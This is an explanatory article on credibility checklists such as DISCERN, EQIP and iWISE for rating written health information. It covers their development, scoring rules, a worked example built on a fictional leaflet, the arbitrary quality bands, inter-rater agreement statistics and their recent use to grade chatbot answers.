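# Credibility checklists for health information and their use in grading AI-generated text

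## What credibility checklists measure

A credibility checklist is a list of questions for judging a piece of health information, such as a hospital leaflet, a charity's booklet or a web page. A rater answers each question about the text, such as whether it names its sources, carries a date or describes the risks of the treatment. Each question is called a criterion, or item, and the answers usually add up to a score. Health researchers have published such lists since the late 1990s. McCool, Wahl and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Written Patient Information for Eczema in German*, put the number of instruments for rating patient information at more than 500.

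### Why health researchers turned to checklists

In the 1990s, doctors in Britain were starting to share treatment decisions with their patients, who needed written information to take part. According to *The DISCERN Handbook* (Charnock, 1998), the manual for the checklist that appears most often in this field, only a small proportion of the available material was based on good evidence, and many publications gave inaccurate or confusing advice.

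The web then made much more health information available. In 2024, 58% of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union looked for health information online, according to *Development of a Validated Lay Checklist (Info Without Side Effects)* (Griebler, Klerings and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a European survey in which more than half of users had trouble deciding whether what they found was trustworthy.

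Most readers cannot check health claims against the evidence themselves. They would have to find the relevant trials, judge how well the researchers ran them, and weigh them against each other. Experts can do this, but it takes work even when they hurry. To establish whether 100 web pages were correct, Griebler and colleagues used "ultra-rapid" evidence summaries on ten health questions, for which the Austrian fact-checking service Medizin transparent had systematically searched for and appraised studies. Two researchers then rated how strongly each page stated its claim. Readers won't do this much work for every page, so a checklist has them look instead for visible features that careful authors tend to provide.

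### Quality, credibility and accuracy

Accuracy is the narrowest of the three notions. A text is accurate if its claims match the best research evidence and reflect how strong that evidence is. A text is credible if what readers can see gives them grounds for believing it. Griebler and colleagues prefer the word "trustworthiness", which they treat as one dimension of credibility. They say laypeople cannot judge facts directly, so they have to use trustworthiness as a proxy for correctness. Quality is the broadest term. McCool and colleagues include in it accuracy, clear presentation, recency, conflicts of interest, the author's qualifications and pointers to further help.

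The three do not always occur together. Suppose a leaflet states that treatment X has no known long-term side-effects. A footnote cites a randomised trial in a named journal, the leaflet gives its author, date and funder, and the prose is clear. Since then, two larger trials have found kidney damage. The leaflet is credible and in most respects well made, but its most important claim is wrong. Now suppose that an unsigned, undated and unreferenced sheet on the clinic's noticeboard warns patients about their kidneys. The sheet is accurate, but a rater with a checklist would mark it down. Charnock uses a very similar footnoted sentence about side-effects to show what earns full marks for naming sources.

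Charnock states that DISCERN cannot show whether information is true or rests on sound evidence, because that "would require checking against other sources". The instructions for individual questions give the same warning throughout. A high mark for dates shows that the text includes them, but not whether the information is current. A high mark for benefits means that the text mentions some benefit for each treatment it describes, but the rater cannot tell whether the list is complete. The University of Oxford's *DISCERN* page, which now hosts the instrument, repeats the limit.

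A checklist that relies only on the publication being rated cannot test that publication's claims against outside evidence, however good the questions are. Charnock wanted a tool that anyone could apply to a single publication without specialist knowledge or a second source, and later designers made the same choice. *MAPPinfo* (Kasper, Lühnen and colleagues, 2023) includes only criteria that a rater can observe without consulting other sources, and Griebler and colleagues rejected candidate items that required outside material or prior knowledge.

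According to Charnock, a DISCERN score measures how reliable a publication is as a source of information. Raters assess this by looking for the most common causes of error: the information may be out of date or biased, it may leave out other treatments, or the reader may have no means of checking it. This approach is reasonable, but it works only if texts with these faults are wrong more often than texts without them.

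### The development of DISCERN

A team from Oxford, the Buckinghamshire health authority and a health-information charity ran the project, with money from the British Library and the National Health Service (NHS) research programme. They recruited an expert panel of fifteen, including three hospital specialists, three representatives of self-help groups, two general practitioners, a medical publisher, a health journalist, a patient and a member of the Plain English Campaign.

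The panel started with a random sample of patient information on three conditions: heart attack, endometriosis (in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body) and chronic fatigue syndrome. The team chose these conditions because they had different amounts of research evidence. Presumably, a checklist based only on heart attack information would have worked for illnesses with many trials but not for others. The panel included a relevant specialist and a self-help representative for each condition.

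The team drafted the instrument from what the panel found in this sample, and the panel tried the draft on a new random sample covering the same three conditions. The team then measured how closely the panel members' ratings matched, using kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, and the panel debated the results before the instrument was redrafted. For the final test, 13 members of self-help groups and 15 information providers, all from outside the panel, rated a random sample of leaflets from 19 major national self-help organisations and filled in a questionnaire about the instrument.

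The journal paper that followed the handbook, *DISCERN* (1999), reports that agreement on the overall rating was best among the panel and weakest among the self-help members. It also reports good "face and content validity", meaning that participants found the questions sensible and thought they covered the right topics. Neither test involved comparing the leaflets' claims with the research, so the assumption about the causes of error was still untested when DISCERN went into use.

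### The main instruments

The table lists DISCERN and seven other instruments that recur in research on health information.

| Instrument | Year | Items | Scale | Intended user | What the items cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HONcode | 1996 | 8 principles | Met or not met | Website publishers seeking a certificate | Authors' credentials, privacy, sources, funding, advertising |
| JAMA benchmarks | 1997 | 4 | Yes or no | Readers of medical web pages | Authorship, attribution, disclosure, currency |
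| DISCERN | 1999 | 15 plus an overall rating | 1 to 5 | Patients and information providers | Aims, sources, date, balance, uncertainty, benefits, risks, alternatives |
| EQIP (Ensuring Quality Information for Patients) | 2004 | 20; 36 in a later version | Yes, partly, no or not applicable | Health professionals | Content and sources, plus language and layout |
| Global Quality Score | 2007 | 1 | 1 to 5 | Researchers rating websites | General impression of quality and usefulness to patients |
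| Brief DISCERN | 2009 | 6 | 1 to 5 | Patients and general consumers | Reliability and treatment information |
| MAPPinfo | 2023 | 19 | 0 or 1, some items also 0.5 | People with basic knowledge of evidence-based medicine, no rater training | Target group, transparency, content, presentation |
| iWISE (Info Without Side Effects) | 2026 | 7 | Yes or no | Laypeople without training | Advertising, balance, jargon, independence, sources, scientific support, date |

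The JAMA benchmarks come from an editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *Assessing, controlling, and assuring the quality of medical information on the Internet* (Silberg, Lundberg and Musacchio, 1997). They are the easiest to apply, since a rater only has to look for four kinds of disclosure. The Global Quality Score is the loosest. A rater gives a single mark, from 1 for a source of no use to patients to 5 for an excellent one, so two raters can give the same mark for different reasons.

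Checklist designers disagree about whether to score presentation. Charnock left layout and readability out of DISCERN, arguing that others had covered them well and that an attractive, readable leaflet may still be uninformative. EQIP does score presentation, and McCool and colleagues count seven of its 20 items as questions of language or design. A pleasant style can therefore raise an EQIP score but should not affect a DISCERN score.

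Researchers developed the newest tools because they were dissatisfied with older ones. Kasper and colleagues reviewed 27 tools against four requirements: the tool had been validated, included all criteria supported by research, left out unsupported criteria, and had instructions for applying each criterion. No tool met all four. Griebler and colleagues objected to MAPPinfo, the tool Kasper's group then developed, because its English version needs 12 pages of explanation and its testers were nursing and medical students. To develop their own tool, iWISE, Griebler and colleagues interviewed 19 lay users about a 23-item draft, had another 20 try a revised draft on real web pages, and kept seven items. They also tested their items against the correctness of web pages, which DISCERN's developers had not done.

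Unlike the other checklists, HONcode was also a certificate. The Health On the Net Foundation, based in Geneva, reviewed websites that applied and let those that complied with its eight principles display a seal. On an archived page for visitors, the foundation says the seal certifies that a site follows these principles, which concern how a publisher behaves.

The HONcode scheme has ended. *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued'* (Cherian, 2023) reproduces the notice on the foundation's website, which gave 15 December 2022 as the closing date and explained that the foundation could no longer maintain the service. According to its page *HON Affiliation*, the Australasian Menopause Society held accreditation for 17 years, still posts its final certificate, and still follows the principles, but the foundation no longer checks that it does. A HONcode seal on a web page today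 is therefore evidence about the past at best. Seals may never have carried much weight with the public, since only one of Griebler and colleagues' 20 lay testers marked an item about them as especially important.

### Transparency criteria and content criteria

Most items in these checklists fall into two groups. Transparency criteria concern what a text discloses about its origin, such as its author, date, sources or funding. Content criteria concern what the text covers, such as benefits, risks, alternatives or uncertainty. Items on wording and layout belong to neither group.

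Kasper and colleagues build the division into MAPPinfo. Under transparency they ask whether the text

- names its authors,
- discloses who paid for it,
- discloses how the publisher handles conflicts of interest,
- indicates how up to date it is,
- names its sources, and
- explains how the authors searched for evidence.

Their content items cover the health problem, the options, the uncertainty of outcomes, the natural course of the disease, benefit, harm and, for diagnostic questions, the quality of the test. The 36-item EQIP is divided similarly. *Written patient information materials used in general practices*, a study of leaflets from Austrian general practices, lists its 18 items on content, six on identifying data such as funding, sources and publisher, and 12 on structure.

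All four JAMA benchmarks are transparency criteria, so a web page can meet them all without mentioning any risks. DISCERN focuses more on content. Questions 8 to 14 cover uncertainty, how each treatment works, its benefits and risks, the outcome without treatment, quality of life and the existence of alternatives. Only Questions 4 and 5, on sources and dates, are clearly about transparency. Question 6, on balance, covers both content and transparency, because the rater considers whether the text promotes one treatment, whether it draws on several sources and whether an outsider has assessed it. The remaining questions concern the publication's aims, its usefulness to the reader and where to find more information.

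Some statistical evidence supports the split. *Brief DISCERN, six questions for the evaluation of evidence-based content* (2009) describes developing the short version from ratings of 388 mental health websites. A factor analysis, which looks for items whose scores rise and fall together, produced two clusters, one for treatment information and one for reliability, so a site can score well on one without scoring well on the other.

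The boundary of the transparency category is partly a matter of convention. Griebler and colleagues collected 1,740 items from 73 documents, and transparency was the largest category, with 450 items. They put questions about references under the presentation of information, whereas Kasper and colleagues count naming sources as transparency. Here, naming sources counts as transparency because a reference list discloses where the text came from.

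When a text meets the transparency criteria, readers infer that it was prepared with care, because an author who lists sources has presumably read them and a publisher who names its funder has less to hide. When it meets the content criteria, they infer from its coverage that it is balanced. Either inference can be wrong. For example, Charnock gives full marks for risks to a leaflet on a single treatment if it says that side-effects include dizziness, muscle pain and insomnia. The leaflet would still get full marks if the treatment caused none of these and damaged the liver instead.

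A rater also learns little about how the text was produced. According to Kasper and colleagues, MAPPinfo cannot appraise development methods or user involvement. *Making High-Quality Health Information More Visible* (Schaefer, Koch and colleagues, 2026) responds to the uneven quality of online information by proposing criteria for providers' methods, so that the assessment covers the organisation rather than the page.

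All eight instruments were developed for texts that people wrote and organisations published under their own names. Many patients now get their answers from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text, and researchers have used the same instruments to grade those answers. *Assessing the readability, quality and reliability of responses* applies the Global Quality Score and EQIP to answers about low back pain from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. *Quality, transparency, and readability of artificial intelligence chatbot responses* combines DISCERN and EQIP with a measure of "transparency cues" to assess chatbot answers about a rare bone disease.

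It is uncertain whether credibility checklists can grade AI-generated text, because they rest on assumptions about how a text was written. A reference list in a leaflet normally records what somebody read, and a date normally marks when somebody last revised the text. Neither can be assumed when an LLM is the author. Griebler and colleagues left AI-generated summaries out of their study. *Artificial intelligence as a source of psychotherapy-related psychoeducation* reports two psychiatrists' EQIP ratings of AI answers and cautions that some items, written for leaflets, may not suit such text.

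## How a rater scores a text with DISCERN

A DISCERN rater reads the whole publication, then answers 16 questions about it. Questions 1 to 8 cover its reliability, meaning whether a reader can trust it as a source. Questions 9 to 15 cover its information about treatment. The rater finishes with question 16, an overall rating.

Raters score each question from 1 to 5. A 5 is a definite yes, meaning that the publication fully meets the criterion, and a 1 is a definite no. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 all mean "partially", and Charnock leaves the rater to decide how serious the shortcomings are. The form has hints under each question, and the handbook adds fictional examples, but none of them shows how a 2 differs from a 4. The rater may leave out a question that does not suit the publication, such as the one about what happens without treatment when the publication is a leaflet on labour and birth.

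### Sources, dates and balance

For Question 4, on sources, the rater checks whether the main statements about treatment have references and whether the publication has a list at the end or some other means of tracing each source. A publication needs both to score a 5. It gets a partial score if it has only one of them or if only some of the main statements have references, and a 1 if it mentions no sources.

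Many kinds of source count under this rule. A statement credited to a patients' association, with the association's address at the end, can earn full marks. Charnock sets no minimum number of references, so one may be enough. The current form on Oxford's *DISCERN* page also allows links to online sources. Naming the publication's author does not count, because nearly every publication does so. A "further reading" list does not count either, since the author may not have used anything on it.

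Charnock expected few publications to do well on this question, because leaflets still rarely included references in 1998. Some publishers still rarely cite sources. In *Quality and reliability of clear aligner information on Brazilian orthodontists' websites*, 93.8% of 113 sites got the lowest mark for sources.

Question 5 is about dates. To score a 5, a publication must give a date for every source it acknowledges, because a new leaflet may use old research. The publication's own date earns only a partial score by itself, and the date of a reprint does not count, since a reprint contains nothing new. A publication that scores 1 for sources cannot score high for dates, because it has no acknowledged sources to date.

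Question 6, which covers balance, depends more on the rater's general impression. Warning signs include alarming language, evidence from single cases, and a focus on one treatment with no mention of others. Charnock tells raters to ignore the author's reputation, since respected doctors and charities can produce poor information. A publication that relies on a single source, or reveals none, should never get a high score. A leaflet with one well-documented source can therefore earn a 5 on Question 4 but only a moderate score on Question 6. A leaflet with no sources loses marks on Questions 4, 5 and 6.

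Questions 1 and 2 are also linked. For Question 1, the rater checks whether the opening makes the aims clear: what the publication covers, what it leaves out and whom it is for. For Question 2, the rater checks whether the publication achieved those aims. If Question 1 gets a 1, the rater skips Question 2 because there are no clear aims to check against.

Researchers do not always follow this rule. *Content and Quality of Information Websites About Congenital Heart Defects* reports the lowest mark on Question 1 for 55 of 67 websites, so at most 12 should have a score on Question 2. But it reports the lowest mark on Question 2 for 56 of the 67.

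### Uncertainty, benefits and risks

To score a 5 on Question 8, a publication must clearly refer to some uncertainty about treatment. It might explain that experts disagree, that good studies are lacking, or that nobody can predict who will benefit. One of Charnock's examples of a 5 is a single sentence saying that a minority of women will have side-effects and that it is not always possible to know beforehand which women. Raters should be wary if a publication claims that a treatment works for everyone.

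A text can also easily score a 5 on questions 10 and 11, because it needs only one benefit and one risk for each treatment. It doesn't matter how large the benefit or risk is or who is likely to experience it. One of the full-mark examples for benefits is a sentence promising most people a complete cure within a few weeks, with no figures or source.

Because the rule applies to each treatment, it favours publications that describe only one. A booklet that explains the risks of five treatments in detail but omits those of a sixth gets only a partial score for risks, even though readers learn far more from it than from a leaflet that names one side-effect of one drug.

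### A worked example

This leaflet is fictional, and so is the trial it cites.

> **Vitamin C and the common cold**
>
> This leaflet is for adults who are thinking of taking vitamin C to prevent or treat a cold. It does not cover children.
>
> Vitamin C helps the white blood cells that fight infection. Adults who take it every day have slightly shorter colds (Hill, 2019). Studies disagree about whether it helps if you start once you are ill. High doses can cause stomach pain and diarrhoea.
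>
> Paracetamol can ease a headache or sore throat. Most colds clear up within ten days without any treatment. If you take other medicines, talk to your pharmacist before you buy vitamin C.
>
> Hill R. Daily vitamin C and the length of colds: a randomised trial. *Journal of Family Health*, 2019; 12: 40–47.
>
> Northfield Surgery, March 2024

A rater might score it as follows.

| Question | Score | Reason |
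|---|---|---|
| 1. Are the aims clear? | 5 | The opening gives the topic, the intended readers and what the leaflet leaves out |
| 2. Does it achieve its aims? | 3 | It covers treatment, but not whether vitamin C prevents colds |
| 3. Is it relevant? | 4 | The advice is realistic, but readers would also want to know the dose |
| 4. Are the sources clear? | 3 | One statement has a reference and a full entry; the others have neither |
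| 5. Are the dates clear? | 5 | The only source has a date, and so does the leaflet |
| 6. Is it balanced? | 3 | The tone is calm and there is an alternative, but only one source |
| 7. Does it list further sources? | 5 | A reference list can count as further reading, and the entry is complete |
| 8. Does it refer to uncertainty? | 5 | Studies disagree about starting once ill |
| 9. Does it describe how each treatment works? | 3 | Yes for vitamin C, no for paracetamol |
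| 10. Does it describe the benefits of each? | 5 | Shorter colds; relief from a headache or sore throat |
| 11. Does it describe the risks of each? | 3 | Side-effects for vitamin C, none for paracetamol |
| 12. Does it describe the outcome without treatment? | 5 | Most colds clear up within ten days |
| 13. Does it describe effects on quality of life? | 1 | Nothing on work, sleep or family |
| 14. Is it clear that there is a choice of treatment? | 4 | It mentions paracetamol and no treatment, but not whom each would suit |
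| 15. Does it support shared decisions? | 2 | One suggestion, to talk to a pharmacist |
| 16. Overall rating | 4 | Useful, with gaps |

Another rater could reasonably move several of the partial scores up or down by a point. The reference to Hill counts towards Questions 4, 5 and 7. If the surgery deleted it from the text and the list, Questions 4 and 7 would fall to 1, and Questions 5 and 6 to perhaps 2. The leaflet would lose ten points, although its advice would be the same.

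Charnock describes Question 16, the overall rating, as an "intuitive summary" and tells raters to trust their own opinion, within loose guidelines. A publication should get a 5 if it scored 4 or more on most questions, and a 1 if it scored 2 or less on most. A 3 is for a publication with about as many high scores as low ones, or with mostly middling scores. Eight of the Northfield leaflet's 15 scores are high, a bare majority, so the guidelines would allow a 5. A 4 seems fairer, since the leaflet raises the question of prevention without answering it.

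### Adding up the scores

Researchers usually add the scores together because a total makes websites easy to compare, although the handbook contains no instruction to do so. Some add Questions 1 to 15, for a maximum of 75, and others include Question 16, for a maximum of 80. The Northfield leaflet scores 56 out of 75 by the first method and 60 out of 80 by the second.

Skipped questions make these totals hard to interpret. *Decoding the Web for Quality Insights on Mouthwash Information in Brazilian Websites* gives the range of the 16-question total as 15 to 80, because raters skip Question 2 when they give Question 1 a score of 1. The effect is larger at the top of the scale. A leaflet with no stated aims and full marks on everything else would score 66 out of 75, because it would lose four points on Question 1 and five on Question 2. The leaflet on labour and birth would lose five points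 because one question does not apply to it.

Texts with the same total can also differ greatly. Suppose another practice, the Hillside Clinic, writes a leaflet on vitamin C and paracetamol that scores 5 on each of Questions 9 to 15. It explains how both treatments work, gives their benefits and risks, and suggests what to discuss with a doctor. However, it gives no sources, date or further reading, and mentions uncertainty only vaguely. Its scores on Questions 1 to 8 are 5, 5, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1 and 2.

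| | Northfield | Hillside |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (Questions 1–8, out of 40) | 33 | 21 |
| Treatment information (Questions 9–15, out of 35) | 23 | 35 |
| Total (out of 75) | 56 | 56 |

The total score does not help readers choose between the leaflets. Readers who want to check the claims need the Northfield leaflet, while those who want to know how paracetamol can harm the liver need the Hillside one.

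Real websites have similarly uneven scores. The Brazilian orthodontists' sites averaged 3.1 for describing the benefits of clear aligners and 1.1 for the risks. The pages on diabetic eye disease in *Review of the Quality and Reliability of Online Arabic Content* averaged 4.59 for relevance and 1.45 for sources.

### Where the quality bands come from

Many researchers also convert the total into a quality rating. In the most common scheme, 15–26 is very poor, 27–38 poor, 39–50 fair, 51–62 good and 63–75 excellent. Both vitamin C leaflets would fall in the good range.

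The DISCERN handbook has no numerical bands, although Som and Gunawardana (2012) attributed these ones to it in *Internet chemotherapy information is of good quality*. They scored the first ten Google results for "chemotherapy" and found a mean of 56.1. Because the bands label that score "good", they argued that health professionals' mistrust of such websites was misplaced. But the professionals were worried that the information might be inaccurate, which DISCERN does not test.

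Later researchers have credited the bands to other sources. *The Quality of Internet Websites for People Experiencing Psychosis* attributes them to "DISCERN scoring criteria". Günzerodt, Garber and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of internet resources on pediatric neurosurgery for caregivers*, cite a 2016 paper on breast cancer websites by Nghiem, Mahmoud and Som. The 2016 paper cannot be the origin, because Som had already used the same bands in the 2012 letter, and they may be even older.

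The cut-offs appear to come from dividing the score range into fifths. Totals run from 15 to 75, a span of 60 points, and a fifth of 60 is 12. Counting up from 15 in twelves gives the published bands, with one extra point in the top one. This calculation does not depend on the quality of any real leaflet. Günzerodt and colleagues, who used the bands for an adapted version of DISCERN, warn that the resulting groups are "not validated quality categories".

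The bands can also contradict Charnock's guidelines for Question 16. If a publication scores 4 on eight questions and 1 on the other seven, most of its scores are high, so a rater may call it good. But its total is 39, one point above "poor". The total can also give a better rating than Question 16 does. *Evaluation of the quality of online patient information* covered 40 websites on complementary medicine for high blood pressure. Their mean total was 52.3 out of 75, or "good", but their mean on Question 16 was 3.49, which the researchers described as moderate.

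Researchers also disagree on the score ranges. *Quality Assessment of Hypertension Treatment–Related Information on WeChat* adds Question 16 to the total but extends only the top band, to 63–80. A text with 59 points on the first 15 questions and a 4 on the last therefore moves from "good" to "excellent". *Integrating large language models into clinical pharmacy education* also uses a maximum of 80 but ends the top band at 75, so totals of 76–80 have no label.

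A 16-question total of 56 would be "good" in the WeChat study, "fair" in *Evaluation of the scope, quality, and health literacy demand*, where that band runs from 39 to 56, and "moderate" in *Quality Assessment of Health Information on Social Media*, which has only three levels. The total also depends on the rater. In *Quality and readability of online patient education materials for trigeminal Neuralgia*, two reviewers' totals for the same page differed by as much as 18 points, more than the width of a band.

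Readers of such a study therefore need the scores on individual questions, because they can't tell from a band alone whether a "good" website resembles the Northfield leaflet or the Hillside one.

### Brief DISCERN and modified DISCERN

Charnock forbids raters to use single questions, or groups of questions, on their own, and DISCERN's *Instructions* on the Oxford website contain the same rule. The scores need to be read together because a 5 for benefits means little until the rater has also looked at risks, sources and balance. But answering 16 questions takes time, and researchers with hundreds of texts to rate have made shorter versions.

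*Brief DISCERN, six questions for the evaluation of evidence-based content* (2009) presents a short version of DISCERN made up of questions 4, 5, 9, 10, 11 and 13. Questions 4 and 5 cover the transparency of the sources, including dates. The other four cover how treatments work, their benefits, their risks and quality of life. Totals run from 6 to 30, and 16 or more is supposed to indicate good content. The paper reports a strong correlation (0.84) between the short and full scores.

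Some later researchers have used the name Brief DISCERN for different questions. Vurture, Jenkins and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Commonly Asked Questions in Urogynecology*, list it as the first six questions of the full instrument: aims, achievement of aims, relevance, sources, dates and balance. None of these comes from the treatment section, so this cannot be the 2009 scale. The researchers still applied the cut-off of 16 and rated nine of ten ChatGPT answers as good, although none had references.

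The choice of questions can change which leaflet scores higher. On Questions 4, 5, 9, 10, 11 and 13, the Hillside leaflet scores 22 points and the Northfield leaflet scores 20. On Questions 1 to 6, Hillside scores 18 and Northfield scores 23. All four totals pass the cut-off, but a cut-off chosen for one set of questions has no established meaning for another.

Karakış Akcan, Özlü Uçan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Source of Patient-Oriented Information on Gingival Recession*, are more open about their changes. They used five items, covering sources, currency, balance, benefits and risks together, and support for decisions. They dropped quality of life because short chatbot answers seldom mentioned it, and they state that their form is not a validated replacement for the original. However, combining benefits with risks can hide an omission. On the full instrument,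 an answer that praises a treatment and omits its dangers gets a 5 for benefits and a 1 for risks, so the scores show the omission. With a single item, the rater has to choose a score in between.

Singh and colleagues introduced a further departure, "modified DISCERN", in 2012 for YouTube videos about rheumatoid arthritis. As Walsh, DiNardo and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Is YouTube a Reliable Source for Laryngomalacia Information?*, a study of videos about a breathing disorder in infants, the rater gives one point for each of five criteria: clarity, reliability, lack of bias, references and mention of uncertainty. There are no partial scores, and the criteria don't include benefits or risks, so a video could get all five points without mentioning side-effects.

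Walsh and colleagues rated 95 videos, of which 56 got one point and none got five. They report these as "DISCERN scores" out of 5, which are easy to confuse with ratings on Question 16. A 3 on Question 16 is a judgement the rater makes after answering 15 other questions, whereas a 3 on modified DISCERN means that a video met three of five criteria.

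## How far trained raters agree

Another rater could have scored the Northfield leaflet a point higher or lower on several items. Researchers therefore usually ask two or more people to rate the same texts independently and report inter-rater agreement, which is how closely their scores match. If agreement is low, one website may score higher than another only because a more generous person rated it.

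### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement:

percent agreement = 100 × (texts on which the raters gave the same answer) ÷ (all texts)

This figure can be high even when the raters have hardly looked. If few pages name an author, two people who answer "no" every time will agree on all of them, and they will usually be right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement to expect if each rater kept the same share of yes and no answers but gave them out at random:

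kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

For a yes-or-no question, the expected agreement is the product of the two raters' shares of yes answers plus the product of their shares of no answers. Suppose two raters check 100 pages for an author's name and disagree on eight, with each rater saying yes to four of the eight. The table shows the result when few pages name an author and when about half do.

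| | Names are rare | Names are common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 8 | 46 |
| Both say no | 84 | 46 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Each rater's share of yes | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Expected agreement | 0.12² + 0.88² = 0.79 | 0.50² + 0.50² = 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Percent agreement is 92% in both cases, but kappa is much lower when names are rare. The lower kappa partly reflects weaker agreement on yes answers. Of the pages that at least one rater marks yes, the raters agree on 8 of 16 when names are rare and 46 of 54 when names are common.

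The effect can be much larger in practice. In *Efficacy of Quality Criteria to Identify Potentially Harmful Information* (Walji, Sagaram and colleagues, 2004), two clinically trained reviewers checked 30 websites about herbal remedies for statements that could lead to physical harm. They agreed on 87% of the sites, but kappa was only 0.26. The published figures imply that both reviewers found a harmful statement on one site, neither found one on 25, and they disagreed on the other four.

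Walji and colleagues also report a version of kappa that adjusts for rare answers. It equals twice the observed agreement minus one, which gives 0.73 for their reviewers and 0.84 for both columns of the table. This version depends only on percent agreement, so it can't show that raters struggle with the rare cases. It is therefore best read alongside ordinary kappa.

Kappa is undefined when both raters give every text the same answer, because the formula then divides zero by zero. McCool and colleagues compared two raters' scores for 20 German eczema brochures. None of the brochures explained what happens without treatment, so all of them failed DISCERN's Question 12. The paper lists a kappa of 0 for this question, which normally indicates chance agreement, although the raters agreed on every brochure. The software that Walji and colleagues used left the result undefined in such cases.

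### Measures for scales and groups of raters

Basic kappa treats all disagreements alike, so on DISCERN's five-point scale, ratings of 4 and 5 count as much disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts smaller gaps less. With linear weights, a gap of one point counts a quarter as much as a gap of four points, and with quadratic weights, a sixteenth as much. Craigie, Loader and colleagues (2002), in *Reliability of Health Information on the Internet*, object that the choice of weights is arbitrary. The choice also affects the result, so weighted kappas are comparable only if the researchers used the same weights.

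Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters who sort texts into categories, such as safe and unsafe. Krippendorff's alpha also allows any number of raters, and it can be used for categories or ordered scales, even when some ratings are missing. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff regarded 0.667 as the lowest value that could be acceptable.

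For scores with many possible values, such as DISCERN totals, researchers normally measure agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts rather than between raters. If the texts' true totals have a standard deviation of 12 points and each rater's errors have a standard deviation of 5, the ICC is 144 ÷ (144 + 25), or 0.85. If the texts are more alike, with a standard deviation of 5, rater errors of the same size give an ICC of only 0.5.

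Raters' scores can differ widely even when their intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is high. In a study by Günzerodt and colleagues, two raters used an adapted version of DISCERN to score 275 web pages on conditions such as hydrocephalus. Their ICC was 0.876, but their totals for the same page differed by 5.3 points on average, nearly half the width of a typical quality band.

Researchers have no shared standard for what counts as good agreement between raters. McCool and colleagues call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.75 "fair to good", while other researchers divide the same range into "moderate" and "substantial". One chatbot study, *A Cross-Sectional Study of Large Language Models in Lung Cancer Information Delivery*, describes an ICC of 0.365 as moderate, but it would be slight on the scale McCool and colleagues use for ICCs.

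### What the tests of DISCERN found

In the 1999 test, the expert panel reached a weighted kappa of 0.53 for the overall rating (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.59). *DISCERN* reports 0.40 for information providers (0.36 to 0.43) and 0.23 for members of self-help groups (0.19 to 0.27). Agreement was higher among people who had used the instrument before and among those who worked with health information.

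The panel's higher agreement is hard to interpret because its members had helped to write the questions and rated different texts with an earlier draft. The providers and the self-help members rated the same sample, so the gap between them is better evidence that professional knowledge helps. This gap also matters more for DISCERN's purpose, because patients were among its intended users and they agreed least.

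Agreement also varied between questions. *A Preliminary Study to Assess a French Code of Ethics* (Darmoni, Le Duff and colleagues, 2002) reports that DISCERN's developers required a kappa above 0.40. The panel's agreement was too low on four of the first eight questions: clear aims, achievement of aims, sources and dates. Agreement was too low on five among information providers and on six among self-help members.

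The presence of sources and dates on this list is surprising, since anyone can see whether a leaflet has them. A study by McCool and colleagues helps explain why they are there. Two raters scored the same 20 brochures with DISCERN and EQIP, and McCool and colleagues calculated a quadratic-weighted kappa for each DISCERN question.

| DISCERN question | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 7. Further sources | 0.90 |
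| 1. Clear aims | 0.89 |
| 11. Risks | 0.78 |
| 14. Choice of treatment | 0.76 |
| 3. Relevance | 0.72 |
| 15. Shared decisions | 0.67 |
| 16. Overall rating | 0.64 |
| 2. Achieves its aims | 0.60 |
| 4. Sources | 0.55 |
| 8. Uncertainty | 0.53 |
| 6. Balance | 0.50 |
| 9. How treatment works | 0.45 |
| 5. Dates | 0.42 |
| 10. Benefits | 0.34 |
| 13. Quality of life | 0.14 |
| 12. Outcome without treatment | 0 |

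A visible feature, such as a date, is easy to rate consistently only if the question about it is simple. The raters' agreement was 0.42 on DISCERN's question about dates and 0.89 on EQIP's. DISCERN's question also covers the dates of the sources and allows three partial scores, while EQIP's allows one. Agreement was also higher with EQIP for benefits (0.73) and quality of life (0.52).

The raters agreed less on EQIP than on DISCERN (average kappa 0.46 versus 0.59), mainly because of EQIP's items on language and layout. Kappa was 0 for medical jargon and −0.21 for tone, so they agreed on tone less often than chance would predict. One rater had a background in medicine and the other in public health, which may explain why they judged jargon differently. The figures for individual items are imprecise because the raters assessed only 20 brochures.

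Tests in other languages have given similar results. *Translating and Adapting the DISCERN Instrument Into a Simplified Chinese Version* reports a kappa of 0.53 and cites 0.53 for a Japanese version and 0.85 for a Brazilian one. It concludes from this comparison that better-qualified raters agreed less, the opposite of the 1999 finding. But the studies used different texts as well as different raters, so the comparison can't show how raters' qualifications affect agreement.

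### How raters prepare

Because Charnock left so much to the rater's judgement, raters often agree on their own rules before they start. McCool and colleagues' two raters read the handbook and the original papers, then met to discuss anything ambiguous. They then worked alone and could not see each other's scores. Günzerodt and colleagues' raters practised together on pages outside the study.

Some training is for the public. *Learning to DISCERN online* describes workshops in which 57 participants (patients, consumer representatives, and health care and information providers) used DISCERN to appraise a health website. They filled in questionnaires before and after the workshop, and again two months later.

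Many studies also have a procedure for settling disagreements. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models be trusted?*, trained two obstetricians to use five checklists and asked a third senior physician to settle differences in their scores. Pu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia*, used a third expert's score as the final one. Adjudication gives each text a single score but does not make the original raters more consistent, so Pu and colleagues were right to calculate agreement from the scores before adjudication.

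Preparing raters does not always make them agree. Darmoni and colleagues had three specialists in medical informatics select ten criteria for online teaching materials, agree on how to score them, and rate 30 resources from "very bad" to "very good". The 30 kappas, one for each pair of raters on each criterion, ranged from −0.19 to 0.33, and none was significantly above zero. Darmoni and colleagues suspected that the raters had not discussed precisely enough what each answer meant. Some resources were whole websites with hundreds of pages, so the raters may also have looked at different parts.

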